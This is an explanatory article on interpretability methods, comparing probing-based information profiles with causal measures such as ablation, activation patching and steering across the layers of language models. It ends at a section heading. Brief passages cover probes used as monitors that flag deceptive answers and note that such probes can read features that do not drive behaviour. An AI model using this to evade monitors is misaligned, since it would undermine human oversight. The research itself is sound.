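# Whether the layers that hold the most information are the layers that drive a network's behaviour

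## What it can mean for a layer to matter

A deep neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers, called activations, from the list it receives. Researchers who want to understand, monitor or change a network often ask which of its layers matter for some variable, such as the sentiment of a film review or the truth of a statement. They can rank the layers in two ways. One is to score each layer by how much information about the variable a second, much smaller model can extract from its activations. The other is to alter the activations at each layer and score the layer by how much the output changes. The two rankings agree in some networks and differ in others, partly because "matter" has several meanings and each kind of measurement captures only some of them.

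### Layer states and layer updates

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, cut a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give each token a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through layer after layer. A layer has two parts: attention, which fetches information from the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on one token's vector at a time. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its result to what is already there, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in their equations. Taken together, the two additions come to

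new state = old state + update

or h(l) = h(l−1) + u(l). Here h(l) is the *layer state*, the full vector of activations after layer l, and u(l) is the *layer update*, what layer l itself contributes. The link that carries the old state forward unchanged is a *residual connection*. Many vision and audio networks have residual connections too.

Applying the rule repeatedly gives h(l) = h(0) + u(1) + … + u(l), where h(0) is the embedding. This running sum is the *residual stream*, and after the last layer a final matrix converts it into scores for the possible outputs. Layer 3's update is therefore still part of the sum at layer 20, unless a later update cancels it. A claim about "layer 20" can concern the state h(20), which includes the updates from all twenty layers, or only the update u(20). This distinction affects both kinds of measurement.

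### Reading and intervening

Researchers measure the information in a layer by recording its activations without changing the network. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier or regressor trained to predict a variable from the activations of a frozen network. To probe for sentiment, a researcher runs positive and negative sentences through the model, stores the layer's activations for each, trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart and tests it on new sentences. If the classifier beats a stated baseline, the variable is *decodable* from that layer by that kind of probe. The kind of probe is part of the definition. In *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) define a probe as the best mapping from activations to the variable, subject to constraints on the mapping's form. Very often the constraint is that the probe must be linear, a weighted sum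 of the activations. The scores for all the layers, in order of depth, form an *information profile*.

Causal measurements change something inside the network and record what happens to the output. *Ablation* removes a component or replaces its output with zeros, its average over a dataset, or its value on another input. *Activation patching* copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) pair sentences such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible", copy activations from one run into the other, and measure how far the output shifts towards the sentiment of the sentence the activations came from. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to a layer state to push the output towards a concept. The direction might be the average state for positive reviews minus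 the average for negative ones. *Gradient attribution* takes less computation because it estimates the effect of a change from the derivative of the output with respect to the activations, without making the change. A *causal profile* gives the score for each layer on any one of these measures.

The two families overlap. Causal tracing, for example, is a form of patching that researchers use to locate facts in language models. They add noise to the embeddings of the subject in a prompt such as "Paris is located in", so that the model loses the answer. They then copy activations from the undisturbed run back in at one layer or a few adjacent ones, and measure how much of the answer's probability returns. This is an intervention, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe the result as an estimate of the "information content" of the activations.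 This description is reasonable because activations that restore the answer must have carried something the answer depends on, in a form that the remaining layers could use. The rest of the network therefore serves as the probe. A statement like "the fact is stored at layer 6" can rest on either kind of measurement, so one has to check which was used.

### Four questions

Someone who asks which layer matters may want to know any of the following:

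- From which layers can a probe read the variable?
- Which layer first computes it?
- Which layer's removal changes the output?
- At which layer does a change made from outside have the most effect?

Different senses of "matter" can pick out different layers, as a study of emotion classification shows. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model with 16 layers, short accounts of events ("I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler") and had it name the writer's emotion from a list of 13. They kept only the cases where its answer matched the writer's. They mainly measured the vector at the last token, from which the model produces its answer.

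A linear probe on the layer state predicts the emotion increasingly well up to layer 10, and then about equally well through layer 16, the last layer.

Fewer layers compute the emotion than hold it. Layer 9 is the first in which the last token attends to the emotionally important words of the account. When Tak and colleagues patched attention updates from one account into another, the emotion transferred only in the middle of the network, at about layers 9 to 11. Patching the feed-forward updates worked at slightly later layers. They infer that attention in these layers gathers the emotional information into the last token's state and that the feed-forward networks just after it process the result. Later layers mostly pass this information along.

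Which layers matter in a removal test depends on what one removes. Zeroing a single attention update does the most visible damage at layer 10, and removing the attention updates after the middle layers hardly reduces accuracy. Zeroing the layer state does serious damage at every layer, including the earliest, because it erases everything written so far at that position.

Which layers appear to matter also depends on how the model is changed from outside. Copying in a whole state from another account had no effect in the early layers, but transferred that account's emotion from about layer 10 to the last layer. The researchers also steered the model using directions for appraisals, which are judgements about an event (how pleasant it was, whether somebody else caused it) from which emotions are thought to arise. Adding the pleasantness direction at layer 9 made the model answer "joy" and "pride"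 more often. Adding it in earlier layers gave results that made no psychological sense, and adding it in later layers did nothing. Their explanation is that the middle layers overwrite early changes, while in the late layers the appraisal directions have become orthogonal to the directions that separate the emotions.

At layer 16, a probe does about as well as at any other layer, the attention update hardly matters, a transplanted state transfers the emotion, and a push along an appraisal direction has no effect. Still, the region around layers 9 to 11 stands out in every test, and Tak and colleagues treat their probing and patching results as confirming each other. Comparing only the depths at which the curves level off or peak would show good agreement in this model.

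The answers also depend on exactly which variable is meant. In GPT-2 small, an older 12-layer language model, Tigges and colleagues found a direction that separates positive from negative words straight after the first layer, but the sentiment of a phrase can take more layers to compute. In "Don't doubt it", for example, the state at "doubt" starts on the negative side and moves to the positive side over the next several layers. One version of the direction showed this flip between layers 1 and 10 in 96% of 27 negation examples.

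Researchers can easily measure one of these things and report another. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, recall an influential argument about BERT, an early transformer for language. It used probe accuracies across layers to conclude that BERT recognises surface features first, then syntax, then meaning. This was a conclusion about when the model processes each property, drawn from evidence about where a probe could read it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, explain that a layer may score well only because the residual stream retains what a much earlier layer wrote. They look instead for the layer where the average probe score rises most steeply. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, toxicity is linearly decodable from early on, but the steepest rise comes at layer 22. That rise is only an indirect sign of computation,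 because their score is a plain dot product and also goes up when the state vector merely gets longer.

### Present but unused, needed but unreadable

Two logical gaps separate the families of measurement, one in each direction.

A layer can contain information that the network doesn't use, so decoding information from a layer doesn't show that the network uses it. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", because a good enough decoder could recognise objects from the activity of the retina, yet nobody concludes that the retina recognises objects. Ivanova and colleagues explain that when each stage of a system depends only on the stage before it, no later stage can contain information about the input that the earlier ones lacked. A probe of unlimited power could therefore read from an early layer anything it can read from a late one. In a transformer, this holds for the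 states of all tokens together, but the state of a single token can gain information from the others through attention.

Palit and colleagues tried to separate the information a layer holds from what drives the output. They approximated Gemma's feed-forward networks with a large set of sparse features, then traced which features fed a sentiment probe at layer 21 and which fed the model's next token. Removing the roughly 200 features that fed only the probe lowered its average score from 28.3 to −12.1 but didn't change the most likely next token in any prompt. Removing the roughly 400 that fed only the output left the score unchanged and changed the next token in every prompt. This contrast is partly a result of the method, since they chose the features by what those features appeared to influence. Removing the features that fed both lowered the probe score and changed the next token in 30%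 of prompts. So only some of what the sentiment probe reads affects the next token. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from probes for truthful and deceptive answers, where many of the features a probe weights heavily are readouts that do not drive the behaviour.

Probe accuracy sometimes cannot rank the layers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe accuracy of 1.000 at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images, although the layers differ in their causal effect on the model's behaviour.

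A layer can also be indispensable when the variable is barely readable from it. In the emotion classifier, zeroing the state in the early layers makes the answer worse because later layers need what those layers hold, yet a linear probe finds little emotion there. Ivanova and colleagues make the same point about grammar. Removing part-of-speech information from an early layer will harm a network even if the network processes parts of speech several layers later. Ablation shows that the output depended on something in the layer, but not whether it was the variable being studied. Some of the damage may even be an artefact, because zeros can push a network into activations it never normally produces, as Ferrando and colleagues caution.

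Whether information is "barely readable" also depends on the probe. When Tak and colleagues replaced their linear probe with a small neural network that had one hidden layer, accuracy in the early layers rose considerably.

### Choosing a layer in practice

The right criterion for choosing a layer depends on the task. A monitor, such as a probe that flags deceptive answers while a model runs, needs a layer from which the variable can be read, so probe accuracy is the obvious guide. However, probe accuracy does not establish whether the model acts on what the monitor reads. Someone adding an extra training loss to an intermediate layer could choose that layer by probe accuracy or by its effect on the model's behaviour, and might get a different layer from each.

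Researchers who edit facts in language models have used interventions to choose which layer to change. ROME, a method that rewrites a single fact by changing the weights of one layer, edits layer 6 of the language model GPT-J by default. This choice came from averaged causal tracing results, but Hase and colleagues found that tracing does not predict where an edit will succeed.

Researchers choose which layer to steer in different ways. A common rule of thumb is to take the middle layer. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes interventions at the five layers where the probe scored best. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, argue that choosing by probe accuracy is a mistake. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which takes text, sound and images, their emotion probe did best at layer 27, the last, but steering worked best at layer 20. *Human Interventions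 as Labels* (2026), a study of failures in language-model agents, reports a comparable pattern in five model families. Its probe scored well above chance from layer 0, because the content of the prompt can be decoded from the start, but pushing along the probe's direction changed behaviour only from a later layer, which differed between families. In the study's Qwen model, the push flipped 23% of cases at layer 24 and none at layers 12 and 20.

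Readability can be a good guide, though. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering Gemma-2-2B at the layer chosen using a readability score worked better than steering at the middle layer for all five groups of concepts compared.

Probes are appealing partly because probing every layer takes much less compute than intervening on every layer. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) describes a compromise. It shortlists the six layers whose states best separate a persona from its opposite, then subtracts the persona's direction at each and checks what the model writes. For sycophancy in a Llama model, layer 15 separated the personas best, but the subtraction worked best at layer 16, where the measured level of sycophancy fell from 100 to about 57. For a hallucinating persona in a Gemma model, the subtraction worked best at layer 42, where the states separated the two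 personas perfectly and the hallucination score fell by 1.5 points.

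## Measuring the information a layer holds

### Mutual information and depth

Information theory has a standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, but it is of little help in ranking layers. Let Y be the variable of interest, such as the sentiment of a review. Its entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits (a fair coin has 1 bit), and H(Y|h) is the uncertainty left to someone who has seen the layer state h. The *mutual information* is the difference:

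I(h; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|h)

The definition assumes an observer who makes the best possible use of h, however much computation that takes.

The *data processing inequality* is the formal statement behind "decoding from the retina": if B depends only on A, B cannot have more mutual information with Y than A has. For the layers of a network, this gives

I(h(0); Y) ≥ I(h(1); Y) ≥ … ≥ I(h(L); Y)

where h(l) stands for the states of all the tokens together. The same holds with the network's input in place of Y. Mutual information can therefore rank a late layer level with an early one but never above it.

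Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory*, objects that residual connections break the chain of layers on which the argument depends. This is true of layer updates. Layer 2 computes its update u(2) from h(0) + u(1), so u(2) can contain information that u(1) lacks. But the chain of layer states stays intact, because h(1) already includes whatever the residual connection carries forward.

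The inequality is often an equality. For continuous inputs and common activation functions, as Alomrani explains, the mutual information between the input and any layer is infinite. If one treats a dataset of n examples as the whole population, the mutual information is log n at nearly every setting of the weights, because different examples almost always produce different activations. Researchers have sorted activations into bins to get values that vary, but the results then depend on the choice of bins. A much-discussed finding that networks first gather information and later compress it may be an effect of the binning.

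Mutual information can also measure causal influence. Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, set one layer's activations to random values and compute their mutual information with the next layer's activations. Because the experimenter randomizes the first layer, any information the two layers share must be an effect of the first on the second, which a probe does not guarantee.

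### What a single token's state contains

The inequality does not apply to the state of a single token, which can gain information from other tokens through attention. In "The film was not good", the embedding of "good" contains no information about the word "not", but the state of "good" after the first layer can. Most probes of language models read a single token's state, so it might still seem that mutual information could be higher at a late layer.

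This gain ends almost immediately if Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) are right. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, they prove that in standard transformer language models two different prompts almost surely produce different final states at the last token. The exceptions have probability zero when the weights start out random and gradient descent trains them for a finite number of steps. They also sampled 100,000 prompts and compared the last-token states in about 5 billion pairs. They counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none in any model or layer they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after layer 1 and 0.620 apart after the last layer.

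A state that identifies the prompt also determines every variable Y that the prompt determines. The mutual information between the state and Y is then H(Y), the maximum, at every layer from the first to the last. The theorem as stated concerns the final state, so the evidence for layer 1 is the collision test. One can build exceptions by hand, for example by giving two words exactly the same embedding. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that the components of a transformer are not strictly invertible, and that the claim of invertibility holds only over a restricted set of inputs.

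Nikolaou and colleagues recover a prompt from the recorded states at every position of one layer. They try out vocabulary items for the first token, running the model on each until the result matches the record, and then go on to the next token. This recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 small without an error, in an average of 28 seconds each. The decoder includes the network itself. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. For ranking layers, this implies that depth changes how hard the information is to extract. A difference of 0.001 between two states is enough to tell the prompts apart in principle, but later layers may not be able to use it.

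### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the difficulty of extraction into the definition. They first fix a *predictive family* V, the set of models that the observer may use, such as all logistic regressions. The family has to include models that ignore the input. H_V(Y|h) is then the lowest average prediction loss (the negative log of the probability given to the true value) that any model in V can reach from h, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without h. Usable information is the reduction:

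I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|h)

If V contains every possible function, the measure equals mutual information. If V contains linear predictions with Gaussian errors of fixed size, it is proportional to the R² of linear regression. When V is a simple family, Xu and colleagues can bound the error of an estimate from a finite sample, which is hard to do for mutual information in high dimensions.

Usable information can rise with depth. An encrypted message, for example, has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, but is useless to a reader without the key. Decryption therefore creates usable information. More precisely, according to *Data Checklist* (2024), such a transformation adds no information and only makes existing information more usable, so it does not contradict the data processing inequality.

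For example, suppose the input is two independent fair bits, b₁ and b₂, and the label is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. The initial state is (b₁, b₂, 0), where the third coordinate is spare. The two bits determine the label, so the mutual information between the initial state and the label is 1 bit.

Logistic regression predicts the probability of label 1 as σ(w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + c), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A positive w₁ raises the prediction for both (1, 0), where the label is 1, and (1, 1), where it is 0. A positive w₂ does the same for (0, 1) and (1, 1). The loss is convex and its gradient is zero at w₁ = w₂ = c = 0, so this is the minimum. The best logistic regression therefore predicts one half for every input, with a loss of 1 bit, and the usable information is 0.

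Now suppose layer 1 computes relu(b₁ + b₂) − 2·relu(b₁ + b₂ − 1), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. This equals the XOR of b₁ and b₂. The layer writes the result into the third coordinate, and a logistic regression can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero by putting a large enough weight on that coordinate. If layer 2 then subtracts the result from the third coordinate, the usable information falls back to 0.

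| State | Mutual information | Usable by logistic regression | Usable by a network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: (b₁, b₂, 0) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| After layer 1: (b₁, b₂, XOR) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| After layer 2: (b₁, b₂, 0) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Only the logistic regression singles out a layer. The choice of score also matters. A linear rule that predicts 1 unless both input bits are 0 is right on three of the four inputs, so a linear classifier can reach 75% accuracy on a state with no usable information.

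Researchers disagree about whether to limit the probes used to measure information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that probing tries to estimate mutual information and that the best-performing probe always gives the best estimate, so it doesn't matter if the probe learns the task itself. The paper accepts that probing may therefore not be well-grounded. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) also starts from the fact that encoding a sentence cannot add information, but concludes that mutual information is the wrong target, because a code that gave every sentence its own arbitrary number would have as much mutual information with any property as a trained model's state. Only this second position works for comparing layers, but it makes every information profile depend on the family of probes used.

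### The choices in a probing experiment

A probe trained to minimise prediction loss estimates how much information in a layer is usable by probes of its class. To profile a network, a researcher chooses a variable, a token position or a way of pooling tokens, a probe class, a data split and a set of baselines, then repeats the measurement at every layer. Each choice can change which layer appears to hold the most information.

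The choice of variable has the most obvious effect on which layer holds the most information. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) probed the 24 layers of BERT-large for eight linguistic properties. Parts of speech became available earliest, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, the roles of participants in an event, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. The claim that "the middle layers hold the most linguistic information" would therefore be true of only some of these properties.

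Token position matters because, in a model that reads from left to right, a token's state cannot contain anything about later words. For a property of a whole sentence, a researcher can read the last token or average over all of them. The average may score well from the embeddings onwards, since single words such as "terrible" reveal much of the sentiment. The last token scores well only once attention has brought the information there, which happened at about layer 9 of 16 in the emotion study by Tak and colleagues.

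Ivanova and colleagues advise choosing the probe class to fit the research question. To find out whether a variable is predictable at all, researchers should use the strongest probe available. To find out whether later parts of the network could read the variable, they usually use a linear probe as a stand-in for those parts, though an imperfect one, because most transformations from one layer to the next are nonlinear. More powerful probes also tend to shrink the differences between layers. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) probed for parts of speech in ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers on top of its word embeddings. A linear probe scored 97.2% on layer 1 and 96.6% on layer 2. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 97.0%, which halved the gap.

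With gaps this small, the data split needs care. Researchers usually stop training the probe when its score on a development set no longer improves, which makes that score slightly too high. Picking the best of many layers by that score has the same effect, so the final figure should come from a separate test set. If the same words occur in training and test sentences, a probe can also do well by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb, without using anything the network computed from context.

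### Baselines and controls

A probe can achieve much of a 97% score without a trained network. Tenney and colleagues predicted 89% of part-of-speech tags correctly from BERT's embeddings alone. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word embeddings through an untrained recurrent network and got 96.3% with a linear probe, 0.3 points below ELMo's trained second layer.

Such baselines show how much of the score is due to training or context. But subtracting the same number from every layer's score leaves the layers in the same order. The order can change only if the baseline varies by layer, as it does in a *control task*.

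To build a control task for part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang give each word in the vocabulary a random tag and use it for every occurrence of that word. "Walk" might be tagged as a preposition throughout. Because the tags are random, linguistic knowledge doesn't help the probe, which has to identify the word from the layer's state and memorise its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's layer 1, a linear probe scores 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scores 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe is only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but 21.6 points more accurate on the control task, because it can memorise much more.

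When predicting part of speech, the linear probe is slightly more accurate on layer 1 but more selective on layer 2 (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the embeddings, and that the probe uses word identity as a shortcut to the part of speech. Accuracy and selectivity don't rank the layers differently for every variable. When predicting each word's grammatical parent, the simplest probe was more accurate on layer 1 (89.7% against 84.5%) and also slightly more selective there (6.7 against 6.2).

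Selectivity is a doubtful basis for choosing between layers. A layer scores lower if word identity is easy to read from it, even if it represents parts of speech just as well as another layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that performance on a control task depends only on the probe. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. That gap would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

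Control tasks are still used, and their design depends on which shortcut a probe could plausibly take. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns each word one random tag, as the original control tasks did. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copies from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outscored the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

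The random labels in a control task must have structure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a control task as random labels assigned to inputs. If every example gets its own random label, no probe can beat chance on held-out data, so selectivity equals accuracy minus a constant and ranks the layers exactly as accuracy does.

### Counting the effort of extraction

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure that includes the effort needed to achieve it. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the layer states, but only the sender has the labels. The sender uses a probe to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the total number of bits includes those needed to convey it.

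One way to count it, the variational code, adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the bits needed for the labels given the probe. The other, the online code, never sends the weights. The sender transmits a first small block of t₁ labels with no model, at log₂K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

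L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i+1 | their states)

Here pᵢ is the probe trained on the labels in blocks 1 to i. The code is short when a probe learns quickly from the state. The online code is easier to run because it needs only an ordinary probe trained on growing portions of the data.

On the same ELMo task, with a larger probe of two hidden layers, Voita and Titov measured accuracies of 97.5% on layer 1 and 97.3% on layer 2. The variational code took 85 kilobits for layer 1 and 103 for layer 2, about a fifth more. The online code took 96 and 115. Layer 1 therefore has a clear advantage in description length but almost none in accuracy. It also has a shorter description length for the random control labels (470 kilobits against 612), which fits the explanation that word identity is easier to read from layer 1.

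Conditional probing deals with word identity more directly. Instead of penalising a layer for it, Hewitt and colleagues give it to the probe for free. They train one probe on the word embedding B together with the layer state h, and another on B with zeros in place of h, and take the difference:

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

This is the usable information that the state adds to the embedding. Unlike subtracting the embedding's score from the layer's, this measure does not penalise a layer for losing information that the embedding contains. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, part-of-speech information seems to decay in the later layers under subtraction. Under conditional probing, the part of that information that is not in the embeddings stays available much deeper into the network. Conditioning did not change the profile across layers for sentiment or named entities.

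The table gives scores for ELMo's two layers from five methods of measuring part-of-speech information. The first three rows use one corpus and the last two use another, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Score for parts of speech in ELMo | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear probe | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1 |
| Selectivity, linear probe | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
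| Description length, variational code (shorter is better) | 85 kbit | 103 kbit | 1 |
| Usable information minus that of the embedding | 0.20 bits | 0.16 bits | 1 |
| Usable information conditional on the embedding | 0.21 bits | 0.20 bits | 1, barely |

Four of the five scores rank the layers in the same order, but the margin ranges from clear to negligible. ELMo is also an old and very shallow model. In a network with dozens of layers, many of them with similar values, the choice of score could more easily determine which layer ranks first.

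### Level and gain

All these scores measure a *level*, which is how much information a probe can get from a layer. We can instead measure the *gain*, which is how much more a probe can get from a layer than from the layers before it. In the XOR example without the erasing step, every layer from layer 1 onwards has a level of 1 bit, but only layer 1 has a gain. Gain comes closer to showing which layer computes a variable, and it is more informative when the level barely changes between layers, as is often the case in recent language models.

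Tenney and colleagues measured both in BERT-large. For the gain at layer l, they trained one probe on layers 0 to l and another on layers 0 to l − 1, then subtracted the second score from the first. Because each probe has access to all the earlier layers, information that the network discards along the way does not count against later layers. For something closer to a level, they trained a probe on a weighted mixture of all the layers and looked at which layers received the most weight.

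For many of the properties, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The researchers attribute this to most cases being settled in early layers by simple cues, with hard cases needing later ones. The highest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layers that still improved the score. Someone looking for "the syntax layer" could therefore use the same experiment to identify two quite different regions of the network.

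Using either kind of score assumes that a single layer is the right unit to measure. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) found that part-of-speech information in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual BERT was spread over several layers with different specialisations. The paper suggests that combining layers may be more useful than selecting the layer with the best overall score.

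### Similarity as a proxy

Some researchers score layers without choosing a variable. In *representational similarity analysis*, they record a layer's states for a set of inputs, compute how similar each pair of states is, and compare the resulting matrix with one from another source, such as a brain recording or a second network. Researchers studying audio models, for instance, score layers by their similarity to a teacher network. A related method, linear predictivity, uses linear regression to predict one system's activations from the other's. People often read a high score on either measure as a sign that the two systems process information alike.

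Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show analytically that this inference can fail. They study a two-layer linear network with hidden state h = W₁x and output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden state to Qh but leaves the output the same for every input. If the columns of H are the original hidden states, the similarity matrix changes from HᵀH to HᵀQᵀQH, which generally differs unless Q is a rotation or reflection. For example, if Q stretches one coordinate tenfold, that coordinate can dominate the similarities while contributing exactly as much to the output as before. The linearly usable information also stays the same, because a new linear probe trained on Qh can absorb Q⁻¹ into its weights and do as well as the old one did on h.

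Braun and colleagues compare whole networks, or versions of one network, rather than layers within a network. But applying a different Q at each hidden layer of a deeper linear network without residual connections could change which layer most resembles a reference without changing any output.

Similarity scores can still be useful. The training data completely determine the similarity matrix among solutions with the smallest weights, or with the smallest hidden activations and output weights. Braun and colleagues prove that robustness to noise in the weights favours these solutions, whereas robustness to noise in the input and good generalisation do not. Ordinary training may well push networks towards them. When Braun and colleagues trained a nonlinear network from small initial weights to recognise handwritten digits, its similarities followed the digit classes.

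Researchers could rearrange a network's hidden activations to look like a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted class on the training set. They also added neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing ones. These neurons change the similarity matrix, and a probe can read whatever they contain, but they have no effect on the output.

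## Measuring what a layer contributes to the output

To measure what a layer contributes to the output, which probes and similarity scores do not show, researchers have to change something in the layer and run the rest of the network, or use derivatives to estimate the effect of such a change. Both approaches require choosing a number that summarises the output, and that choice can affect which layer ranks first.

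### Choosing the output metric

We call the number M. For a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", M could be the probability of "Paris", or 1 if "Paris" is the model's top answer and 0 otherwise. It could also be a *logit difference*. Logits are the scores a model gives to possible outputs before converting these scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, such as "Rome".

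*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) favours the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. The residual stream is a sum and the logits are close to a linear function of it, so a layer that adds 2 to the logit of "Paris" adds about the same amount whatever the other layers contribute. The same increase could raise the probability of "Paris" by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is cruder than probability because it can attribute the whole effect to the one layer that pushes the answer over the threshold. If there is no obvious wrong answer to compare against, researchers can use the KL divergence, which compares the whole output distribution before and after the change.

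### Removing a layer's update

The simplest intervention is to skip a layer. Skipping layer l passes h(l−1) on unchanged, and the later layers compute their own updates from there:

effect of layer l = M(normal run) − M(run with u(l) = 0)

This is *zero ablation* of the update, and it leaves the earlier layers' contributions in place. Zero ablation of the state, as in the emotion study, sets h(l) itself to 0 and so erases those contributions as well.

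Zero is not a neutral value, however. Suppose that along some direction a layer's update is 7 for positive reviews and 5 for negative ones. Zeroing it on a positive review takes away 7, of which 6 is a constant that later layers may rely on for every input. *Mean ablation* puts the average, 6, in place of the 7 and so takes away only the 1 that distinguishes this review from the average. *Resample ablation* uses the value from another input, and if that input is a negative review the change is 2. All three fit one formula:

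effect of layer l = M(normal run) − M(run with u(l) ← v)

where the arrow means "replaced with" and v is zero, the average or the other input's value. A layer can therefore score high under zero ablation because of the constant part of its update, even if it contributes nothing specific to the variable being studied.

These ablations test whether the update was necessary for the output. Each needs one forward pass (one run of the network) per layer and input, and works with any metric.

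### Patching in two directions

Activation patching uses a matched pair of inputs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The first is on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves the activations. The second is on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome". The third is on the corrupted prompt again, but with one activation a(l) replaced by its saved clean value. Here a(l) can be a state or an update, usually at one token. The score is the share of the clean behaviour that comes back:

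restoration = [M(corrupted run, a(l) ← clean value) − M(corrupted run)] / [M(clean run) − M(corrupted run)]

Researchers can also patch the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and measure how much of the behaviour disappears:

damage = [M(clean run) − M(clean run, a(l) ← corrupted value)] / [M(clean run) − M(corrupted run)]

Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction denoising and the second noising. Denoising tests whether the patched activation is *sufficient* to restore the answer, and noising tests whether it is *necessary* to maintain the answer. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing the models that score other models' answers, makes the same distinction. The library uses noising by default and zero ablation only when no matched pair is available.

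Restoring a component and corrupting it can give opposite results, with the same component scoring 0 in one direction and 1 in the other. Suppose components A and B both feed into component C. If C needs both, restoring A alone doesn't recover the answer, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the answer. If C needs only one, corrupting A alone has no effect, but restoring A alone recovers the answer.

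Restoration also makes late components look responsible for work done earlier. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the pair. Restoring the head's output alone does not bring back "Prize", but restoring the neuron's output does, because its saved value already reflects what the head did. Noising, by contrast, identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words.

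Some patching scores are fixed in advance. If a(l) is the whole state at every token, restoration and damage are both 1 at every layer, because the later layers receive no other input. If a(l) is the last token's state at the last layer, the score is also 1, because the model produces its answer from that vector. Part of the plateau in the emotion study, where transplanting the state at any layer from about 10 to the last transferred the emotion, was therefore guaranteed. Patching a layer's update instead of the state avoids this problem.

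The choice of corrupted prompt determines which variable the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching between "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian translation locates where the model represents the language, while patching between prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre locates where it deals with the landmark.

They also warn that the logit difference can produce false positives. If the difference is +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, a patch that only damages the model, leaving "Paris" and "Rome" with equal logits, brings the difference to 0 and gets a restoration score of 0.5. Checking the two logits separately reveals such cases.

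### Direct and total effects

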